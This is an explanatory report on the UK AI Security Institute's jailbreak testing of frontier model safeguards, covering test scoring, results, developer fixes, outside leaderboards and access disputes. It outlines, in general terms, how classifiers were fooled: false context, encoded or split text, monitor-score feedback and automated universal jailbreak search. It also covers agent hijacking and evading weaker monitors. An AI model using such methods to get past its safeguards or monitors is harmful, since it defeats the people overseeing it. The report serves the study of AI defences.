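# The UK AI Security Institute's safeguard testing: its effect on AI developers and its critics

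## How the institute tests safeguards and what it has found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests advanced AI models and advises governments on their risks. It began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. By the end of 2025, it had evaluated more than 30 leading models for abilities ranging from laboratory biology to hacking, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI is not a regulator and cannot fine developers or hold back releases. On its website, it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of the Claude and GPT models, as a voluntary collaboration.

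One of the institute's teams attacks safeguards, the technical measures that developers build to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. In this work, called red-teaming, the testers act as hostile users, look for inputs that make the model answer requests it should refuse (jailbreaks), and report them to the developer. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, said the team had spent two years doing this with most of the leading developers.

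The testers usually face several layers of defence at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published with the model in April 2026, describes the company's layers for cybersecurity. The model is trained to refuse clearly harmful requests. Two classifiers, which are separate AI models, monitor the conversation. A fast one checks whether the topic is cybersecurity. If it is, a slower one identifies what sort of help the answer would give and blocks it if the help is too dangerous. OpenAI may also review, restrict or ban accounts whose traffic looks malicious. A working jailbreak has to beat all of these layers, because getting the model to comply is of little use to an attacker if the request sets off a classifier.

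### How a test is scored

The team looks for a universal jailbreak, one method that works across a range of harmful requests on the same system. A single bad answer counts for little because serious misuse would take many exchanges with the model, and a method that the attacker must reinvent for each question is far less dangerous than a reusable one.

A jailbreak must also produce good answers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 survey of two years of testing, describes the institute's jailbreaks as extracting forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. If the unprotected model gets 80 of 100 test questions right and the jailbroken model gets 78, the safeguards have barely hindered the attacker. If the jailbroken model gets only 30, they have hindered the attacker considerably, even if the model never refused. Answer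 quality was also at issue in 2026, when a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that June. Anthropic replied, as Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek*, that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

Once the testers have a universal jailbreak, they record how many hours of skilled work it took. This "expert time" is AISI's main measure of how strong a safeguard is. Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. It is rough because the hours depend on who is attacking and which tricks they already know. A test on one system also gives only one number, which doesn't show how different the result would be if another specialist started from scratch.

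### The December 2025 results

Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* reported that in the spring of 2024 AISI found four unnamed public models "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", and that all four answered at least a few harmful questions without any jailbreak.

By the time of the Trends Report, the institute had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but some systems took much more effort to break than before. Its main example compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Breaking the earlier system took 10 minutes of expert time, and breaking the later one took over 7 hours. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, which AISI gives as "about 40 times". The rounding is sensible because a difference of a few minutes in the earlier test would change the ratio a lot. If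 that test had taken 15 minutes, the ratio would be 28.

The two times also measure different activities. In the 10-minute test, the red-teamer found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, while in the 7-hour test the team had to invent an attack. The real improvement is arguably that the later developer had closed off the attacks anyone could look up. The team had presumably also become more skilled in the six months between the tests, in which case the ratio of the two times understates the change in the defences. However, the comparison measured success by how often the model complied with harmful requests. AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

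The results from two unnamed systems in one domain, biological misuse, show that a developer can make a safeguard much harder to defeat, and that this happened within about six months. They do not show that the industry as a whole, or even one company, improved fortyfold, because AISI does not identify the developers. They also do not measure safeguards against other kinds of misuse. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended domains, so progress was likeliest there.

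AISI has found that the strength of safeguards varies widely, both between types of request and between companies. Davies described a single model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and about 5 hours. The institute attributes the differences between companies mostly to how much effort each has put into safeguards and which products each chooses to give its best defences. Protection varies by type of request partly because a developer may build a classifier for one category and rely on the model's own refusals for the others. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to block without annoying legitimate customers. Even within one category, the testers have seen models answer some malicious requests directly while refusing similar ones.

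Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to safeguard. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifier, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies that have already been downloaded. AISI reports much less progress here. It mentions early evidence for leaving certain harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, but in the Trends Report it considered the method's precision and effectiveness unclear. A later test on protein models, which AISI announced in October 2026, found the filtering effective and selective, though its effects might not last if someone trains the model further.

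### Capability does not bring robustness with it

AISI found that a model's score on a capability benchmark was only weakly related to how well it resisted attacks. Davies recalled that when he entered the field, some people thought models would eventually understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. To check this, AISI used data from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people attacked many models. It plotted each model's resistance to a selection of those attacks against its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097.

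R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Here, differences in GPQA score account for just under a tenth of the differences in robustness. The correlation coefficient is the square root of R², about 0.31. More capable models tend to be more robust, as Davies acknowledged, but a model's capability is a poor predictor of how hard it is to break. Greater capability may sometimes even make safeguards easier to bypass, because if the main model understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not, an attacker can use it to get past the monitor.

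AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much the developer invests in them. Several of its comparisons support this. The strongest is the thirtyfold gap between domains in one model, because the underlying capability is the same and the difference lies in what the company chose to defend. The R² alone does not establish the conclusion, since the weak link with capability leaves nine tenths of the variation unexplained, and success rates in a competition are a different measure from expert time.

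### Broken, not robust, useless

Three claims tend to run together in discussions of this record, and AISI does not make all of them.

AISI says it could break every system it tested. This finding covers those particular systems when attacked by specialists who had more access than ordinary users get. AISI had evaluated about 30 systems for any purpose by then, and it probably tested the safeguards of fewer, because it does not run every kind of test on every model.

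The claim that "no safeguard is robust" goes further, because it covers systems AISI has never seen and doesn't specify the attacker. A defence that holds off a specialist for 7 hours might stop a novice altogether, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a comparable attack. Davies does come close to endorsing the claim for dedicated adversaries. He thinks the field is a long way from solving the problem, because attackers have responded to each advance in defence with something more sophisticated.

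AISI argues that safeguards are still useful, and neither of these findings implies otherwise. It concedes that safeguards cannot stop someone from eventually offering any given ability without protection, because the cost of building a model with that ability falls quickly. But strong safeguards on the most capable and most widely used systems can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to find. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to put the same ability to good use, strengthen governance, and prepare society for when the protection runs out.

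This seems right, but the buffer may be short. The Trends Report cites outside estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. For hacking skills, AISI reported in July 2026 that recent open models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. If an open-weight model with removable safeguards arrives six months behind the frontier, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model can protect for only about that long.

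Expert time is also a flawed measure of how hard an attack is, because only the first attacker has to spend it. The 10-minute result in the Trends Report was possible because somebody else had already done the work and made it public. So the delay depends on how fast developers find and close jailbreaks after release as well as on how long the first one takes.

### Results from 2026

The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A result for GPT-5.5 followed in April. OpenAI reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including in agentic settings, where the model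 carries out a chain of actions with software tools. OpenAI then updated its defences, but AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. It is therefore unknown whether the same attack would have worked on the released version.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 quotes interim findings from AISI on the model's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that worked for single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, and they were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model in June. AISI warned against using the time taken to compare Fable 5's strength with that of other models, because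 the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long agentic work.

This is a partial break by AISI's own standard. Anyone who repeats the "every system" claim after June 2026 should probably add that the published evidence for Fable 5 covers single questions but not full agentic tasks.

Three months later, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or another recent model, Opus 5. This is compatible with AISI's findings, because "critical" is a narrow category. The severity scale, which Anthropic drafted with partner organisations, rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A universal jailbreak that took government specialists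 several days to find, and that they then kept private, would score low on the last of these. The card's robustness results come from Anthropic and outside testers, but not from AISI. One of those testers, Trajectory Labs, found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests.

### What outside tests found

The best comparison from outside government comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber misuse. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-composed ones. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. They used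 the success rate of the random attacks to estimate the cost of finding a universal one. The table combines the paper's counts with the costs in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-composed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
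| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, more than three quarters of the attacks that an expert put together were universal in at least one domain. Unlike the $58 figure, the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. Nobody found a jailbreak at that price, but 1,000 failures in a row are still compatible with a small success rate.

Two models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while AISI says it has broken everything it tested. Both can be true because the two organisations used different attacks. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out "dynamic" methods, which adjust an attack in response to how the target behaves, and they name AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking among those excluded. FAR.AI measured resistance to fixed and mostly well-known attacks, whereas AISI measures how long a system lasts against specialists who keep adapting. FAR.AI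 acknowledges this limit and describes its leaderboard as a floor, so a model that fails is certainly weak, but one that passes may still be broken by a better attacker.

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, three months after AISI had found one in only six hours. The difference is a hint that harder attacks exist, but OpenAI had changed the safeguards in between, which may explain some of it. There is another hint in OpenAI's later report that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presents those figures as evidence about the model's trained refusals, so the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol may well have blocked much of what the model did not refuse.

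For AISI's argument about buying time, the two models that broke matter more than the two that held. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok, and the delay that one company's safeguards create is worth much less if a rival of similar ability costs $58 to break. (The comparison of Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3, also fits AISI's view that capability alone does not help. The newer model had lost the biological weaknesses that experts found in the older one, but it yielded more universal jailbreaks overall under random search.)

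Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that by early June 2026 outsiders had made about 100,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. It estimates that these attempts took on the order of 1,000 hours. They produced no universal jailbreak, but they did produce jailbreaks for two of the simpler specific tasks. People sometimes mistakenly cite this as a result about Fable 5. A private bounty on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

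The bounty participants' thousand hours without a universal jailbreak are hardly comparable to the few hours AISI took to achieve a first break. The participants averaged about 36 seconds per attempt, which suggests many quick tries and little sustained research. Anthropic notes that they also had no programmatic access to the model, so they could not heavily automate their attacks, and that they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The bounty also required completed hacking tasks, which are harder than the single questions on which AISI had its early success.

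Outside evidence agrees with AISI's on that last point. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days applying Boundary Point Jailbreaking, mostly to Opus 4.8 with the same kind of protection. It got some answers to single questions, made limited progress on agentic tasks and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected these classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but never expected them to be unbreakable. When Fable 5 went on sale, AISI had reported on a little over two days of testing.

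## What developers changed after the tests

After AISI reports a jailbreak, the developer decides how to respond. Blocking the exact attack reported is usually easy, but close variants may still work, and rerunning the original attack will not reveal them. Someone has to try new attacks on the changed system to learn whether it has become harder to break. Anthropic and OpenAI have been fairly open about what the testers found, but much less open about how well the repaired systems resisted further attacks.

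### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of attacks on these classifiers by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies tested several early versions. They also tested the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards.

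Anthropic gave the testers far more access than customers get. It provided models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, so that the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to the protected ones. It also gave them documents on how the safeguards fit together, known weaknesses, and the specific requests that its policies prohibit. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, and they were in touch with Anthropic daily during critical phases.

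Some of the attacks the testers found added false context that led a classifier to pass harmful content. Others disguised harmful text by encoding it or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic says it patched the false-context weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised text. These repairs are useful, but text can be disguised in a great many ways, and a developer can train its classifiers only on the ones it knows about.

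Anthropic made a bigger change after the government testers built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the company's usual detection methods. Anthropic concluded that blocking this one attack would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it restructured its whole safeguard architecture to deal with attacks of that type. This is the clearest published case of a government test changing the design of a defence. However, Anthropic does not describe the new design or give any before-and-after figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change helped.

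The two bodies kept receiving newer versions, so they probably attacked the restructured system, but Anthropic reports no result for it. The company says the testers had recently built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that finding to strengthen its safeguards when it published its account.

Anthropic credits the findings to "government red-teamers" in general, so it is unclear how much AISI contributed to them or to the new architecture. The automated system resembles Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI announced five months later, so that finding may well be AISI's.

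### OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI published its own account the same day, and it does distinguish between the two bodies. According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work covered ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for the user, and GPT-5. It continued through their releases in July and August. The teams met roughly once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again.

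The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned the product rather than its AI models. AISI tested the whole system as a user would meet it, and found configurations in which harmful material could get in or out without triggering moderation. Better model training would not necessarily have fixed this, so OpenAI changed the product's configuration. In response to other reports, it corrected how it enforced its usage policies. It also gave some classifiers extra training on their weak points, and measured its monitoring system against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found using manual and automated attacks.

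According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full moderation system ended up substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags.

This case offers the best evidence of real improvement among those in which a developer describes its repairs, because the same team attacked the system repeatedly and compared later versions with earlier ones. However, AISI's judgement is reported by OpenAI, which gives no hours or success rates. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short statement, welcomes both companies' posts and refers readers to them for details. AISI therefore presumably accepts OpenAI's account of its view, but it did not set out the evidence itself.

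The same OpenAI post describes work that CAISI did separately from the UK institute. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It first thought attackers could not use them, but then found a way to combine them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

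Those flaws endangered users, while misuse safeguards are meant to prevent users from doing harm. The speed of the repair is also a poor guide to AISI's work, because an engineer can close a specific software hole in a day, but nobody has a comparable fix for the general tendency of models and classifiers to fail against cleverly designed inputs.

### Why testers' access makes attacks easier

AISI's testers could read the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitoring models, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it reaches a decision, so they could see what had led a monitor to flag an attempt. An ordinary attacker learns only that the message was blocked. Anthropic's classifier scores serve a similar purpose. Suppose a message scores 0.9 for harmfulness, a reworded version scores 0.7, and the classifier blocks both. The tester can see that the rewording lowered the score and continue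 in the same direction.

OpenAI also switched off individual protections during testing so that AISI could attack one component at a time. This is much easier than attacking the complete system and guessing which layer blocked a message. Both companies supplied "helpful-only" models, which lack some or all of the usual refusals and gave the testers a baseline for scoring a jailbreak's answers.

The biggest difference between AISI's testing and a real attack may be that OpenAI disabled account bans for AISI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a jailbreak sets off 500 flags and OpenAI bans an account after 20. AISI could do all the work from one account, while a criminal would need 25 and would have to keep OpenAI from linking them. OpenAI says its monitoring would therefore probably flag anyone trying to develop such an attack, and that a ban would eventually follow.

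So AISI's figures for expert time understate how long an equally skilled outsider would need, though nobody has measured by how much. This applies only to developing a jailbreak, not to reusing a finished one, which may trigger few flags or none. Real attackers also have some advantages over AISI, such as being able to spend months on one system.

### GPT-5.5 and its successor

For the testing of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave AISI a version representative of the one it planned to launch, and another with fewer refusals on cyber requests. A configuration problem then kept AISI from checking the updates that followed its six-hour jailbreak. (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the problem in the deployed version, which would be more worrying. OpenAI's system card places it in the version given to AISI, and is the more direct source.)

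This mattered more than it would have for a weaker model. AISI found that GPT-5.5 could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. But OpenAI was putting the model on general sale and relying on safeguards to keep people from misusing those skills.

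In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the final safeguards worked. Hashim accepted that they may have been good and that account monitoring adds some protection, but complained that OpenAI was judging its own work and was not obliged to wait for AISI.

OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with other outside testers, and reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak they had found. That result does not show how well the system would resist a new attack from a team as skilled as AISI's, and OpenAI does not say whether it also reran AISI's own jailbreak.

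The evidence from OpenAI's next model is indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes a new kind of classifier on the two larger models in the family, which monitors patterns in the model's internal activity as it produces an answer. If the patterns look dangerous, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, stop roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models.

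AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agentic tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and OpenAI's model appeared to keep its full ability while jailbroken. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expects that more testing would reveal similar ones.

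This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each report leads to a lasting repair. OpenAI gives no exact times for GPT-5.6, so we can't compare it directly with the six hours for GPT-5.5, but there is no sign of a large increase. Since FAR.AI's fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's changes most likely stopped weaker attackers but made little difference to well-informed specialists.

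OpenAI released the model anyway. It maintains that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that the aim should be to make them slow and expensive to find. For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that its safeguards still covered them. It seems likely that these included AISI's jailbreaks, in which case AISI's reports remain useful after the model they describe is out of date.

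### Does government testing improve industry practice?

Anthropic argues that working with governments is useful because they know things a company doesn't, particularly about cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how real attackers operate. This is plausible, but a good private red-teamer without a security clearance could find most of the weaknesses the two companies describe, such as disguised text, misleading context and gaps in a product's configuration. National security expertise probably matters more for deciding which requests are dangerous and judging whether an answer would really help an attacker. Anthropic does say that the two bodies challenged its assumptions about threats and pointed out where it needed more evidence.

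The case for deep access and repeated rounds is stronger, because both companies say that testers who work on a system for months find more complex flaws than testers who see it once. But this does not require a government either. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used four private red-teaming organisations, which had access for over a month and could see the monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

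Nobody knows what the companies would have fixed without AISI, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. OpenAI was already putting a lot of effort into testing. In 2025 its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other stress-testing. In 2026 it used over 700,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one chip running for 80 years, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark called CyberGym when using the best jailbreak from this search, and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI does not credit AISI with any part in those fixes.

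Yet AISI still broke the same model in every round, which suggests that it was finding jailbreaks the others had missed. This is the closest thing to a comparison that exists, and it counts in AISI's favour, but it is imperfect because OpenAI does not say how AISI's rounds were timed relative to the other work, or how many of AISI's jailbreaks the private testers had also reported. A large overlap would mean that AISI added little, while a very small one would mean that it added a lot and that many more jailbreaks probably remain undiscovered. OpenAI could publish the size of the overlap without revealing how any of the attacks work.

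Another problem is that the companies are reporting on themselves. This matters little for the flaws, since a company has little reason to invent a universal jailbreak of its own product. Claims about the repairs deserve less trust, because both companies benefit from appearing cooperative and appearing to have dealt with the problem. The British government has an interest here too. Its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that AISI's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems", and presents this as proof of the country's commitment to responsible AI. The companies' accounts from 2025 support the claim with examples but not measurements.

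### Guidance for developers

Red-teaming helps only the companies that take part, but AISI's published guidance could in principle reach the rest. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which AISI published in February 2025, sets out a five-step process with an accompanying template of questions.

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it makes. "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" is a usage policy. "Safeguards must prevent users from being able to" is a requirement that someone can test.
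2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use, including those that keep dangerous users out altogether and those that keep the defences effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, and has third parties either produce some of this evidence or assess it.
4. It plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. It decides whether all this is enough, and ideally shares its reasoning with outsiders and publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

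OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.5 fits much of this. Its system card states a threat model, describes the layers of defence and reports outside testing. It falls short on the third step, because AISI did not assess the final configuration. The similarities don't show that OpenAI was following AISI, which consulted developers when it wrote the principles, so developers may have shaped some of them.

The principles don't specify how strong a safeguard has to be. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, introduces a worked example that AISI wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. In it, a hypothetical developer has its safeguards attacked to estimate how much effort it takes to get past them. It feeds this estimate into a model of how many real attackers that much effort would deter, along with estimates of what the AI can do and what harm could follow. The model produces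 a level of risk, which the developer compares with a limit it set beforehand. After release, the developer keeps measuring, for instance by offering a bounty for jailbreaks, and strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment if the risk rises too high.

A limit of this kind would tie AISI's results to developers' decisions. A result of "six hours" would be either enough or not enough, and the developer would have said in advance what it would do in each case. But the model depends on numbers no one knows well, above all how many people would attempt a serious attack and how easily they would give up. A developer that wanted to release could probably find defensible assumptions to justify it.

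AISI has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, on how to handle jailbreaks found by the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises their advice of September 2025. They broadly welcomed the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched. They recommended that developers clearly define what counts as a success, address known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting through reports takes a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They left open how to rate the severity of a jailbreak, among other questions. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were working with partners on shared rating scales, though neither company attributes this to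 the British advice.

In the month that advice came out, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) reported in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that 36% of the 264 companies they examined, or about 95, offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. These figures describe practice before the advice could have had much effect. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which looks for jailbreaks itself, and so has both first-hand experience of the problem and an interest in how it is solved.

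The guidance also hasn't brought weaker developers up to the level of the strongest. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledged in December 2025 that protection still varied between companies, and FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found the same. These findings count against the broader claim that government testing has raised standards across the industry, though not against what AISI did for OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's partnerships are spreading, and one that it announced with Microsoft in May 2026 includes safeguard testing, but companies can still ignore the guidance without penalty.

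## Who decides which models the institute may test

Developers can refuse the tests and ignore the guidance. AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release until testing is finished, or fix a flaw. Anthropic could therefore put Fable 5 on sale while AISI was still modifying its attack, and OpenAI could launch GPT-5.5 before AISI had checked the final safeguards. If the testers found a serious danger, they could advise the developer and warn ministers, but, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, they could not compel the developer to act.

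The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, but it had no right to access the models, so ministers relied on promises. Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to let the institute test their latest models before release.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, cited reports that three of the four major developers had not provided the access AISI had requested, despite the earlier promises. It did not name the three. It added that companies that did grant access usually let AISI send prompts to the model through a programming interface but not see the training data.

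These complaints describe the institute's first six months and are now out of date, because the voluntary arrangement has improved a great deal without any new law. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the testers unprotected models and showing them how the companies' monitors reached decisions. In early 2026, when Anthropic judged the original Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release, AISI was the only non-American body with access to assess its safety, according to an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

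### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

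The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic maintains that this was routine defensive work and that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) independently reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The judgement that the bypass was minor comes mainly from Anthropic,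 which had an obvious interest in reaching it.

The American government took a model off the market over a weakness in its safeguards and kept it off until the developer had repaired them. AISI has no power to do this. Anthropic's account of the episode does not mention AISI. Amazon found the bypass, and CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested the old and new safeguards. An order about foreign nationals, taken literally, would have covered most of AISI's staff, though the institute may have had a separate arrangement.

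Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It made no equivalent promise to the British institute in that post. That summer the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* described Britain as dependent on commercial relationships with foreign developers, which can be altered or withdrawn. Events over the next few weeks showed this fairly directly.

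### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it, as the *Financial Times* first reported. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both describe this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

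The basic facts are not in dispute. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of US organisations" and mentioned talks with the US government about widening access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. However, the claim that the decision caused concern within AISI and the civil service comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

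The loss was serious, but AISI could still attack Fable 5.1, which was on general sale, as any customer could. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards. But without Anthropic's help, AISI would have had no version with weaker safeguards to work from, and it could not have influenced the release.

OpenAI behaved differently in the same week. It released its most advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the same day, includes AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its behaviour, so the institute must have done this work before the release.

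Three weeks later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them, a request that may explain Anthropic's decision. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, made the request with the stated aim of securing American systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

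Politico relied on that official and one other person, both unnamed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment. Because US and British officials described the same request, it very probably happened, but its date and exact terms are much less certain. A policy covering every new frontier model would explain the case of Mythos 5.1, but not why AISI had been able to test Astra. US agencies may have already finished with Astra, or they may have worried more about a model with loosened safeguards.

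It is also unclear how much choice the companies had. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" them to stop sharing, but most accounts describe a request. Even if it was a request, Anthropic would presumably have thought hard before declining, because it had lost its two best models to an export order three months earlier.

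*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) went beyond the evidence by connecting the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three had launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. AISI may well have missed the chance to test them before release, but the reports do not establish this for each model.

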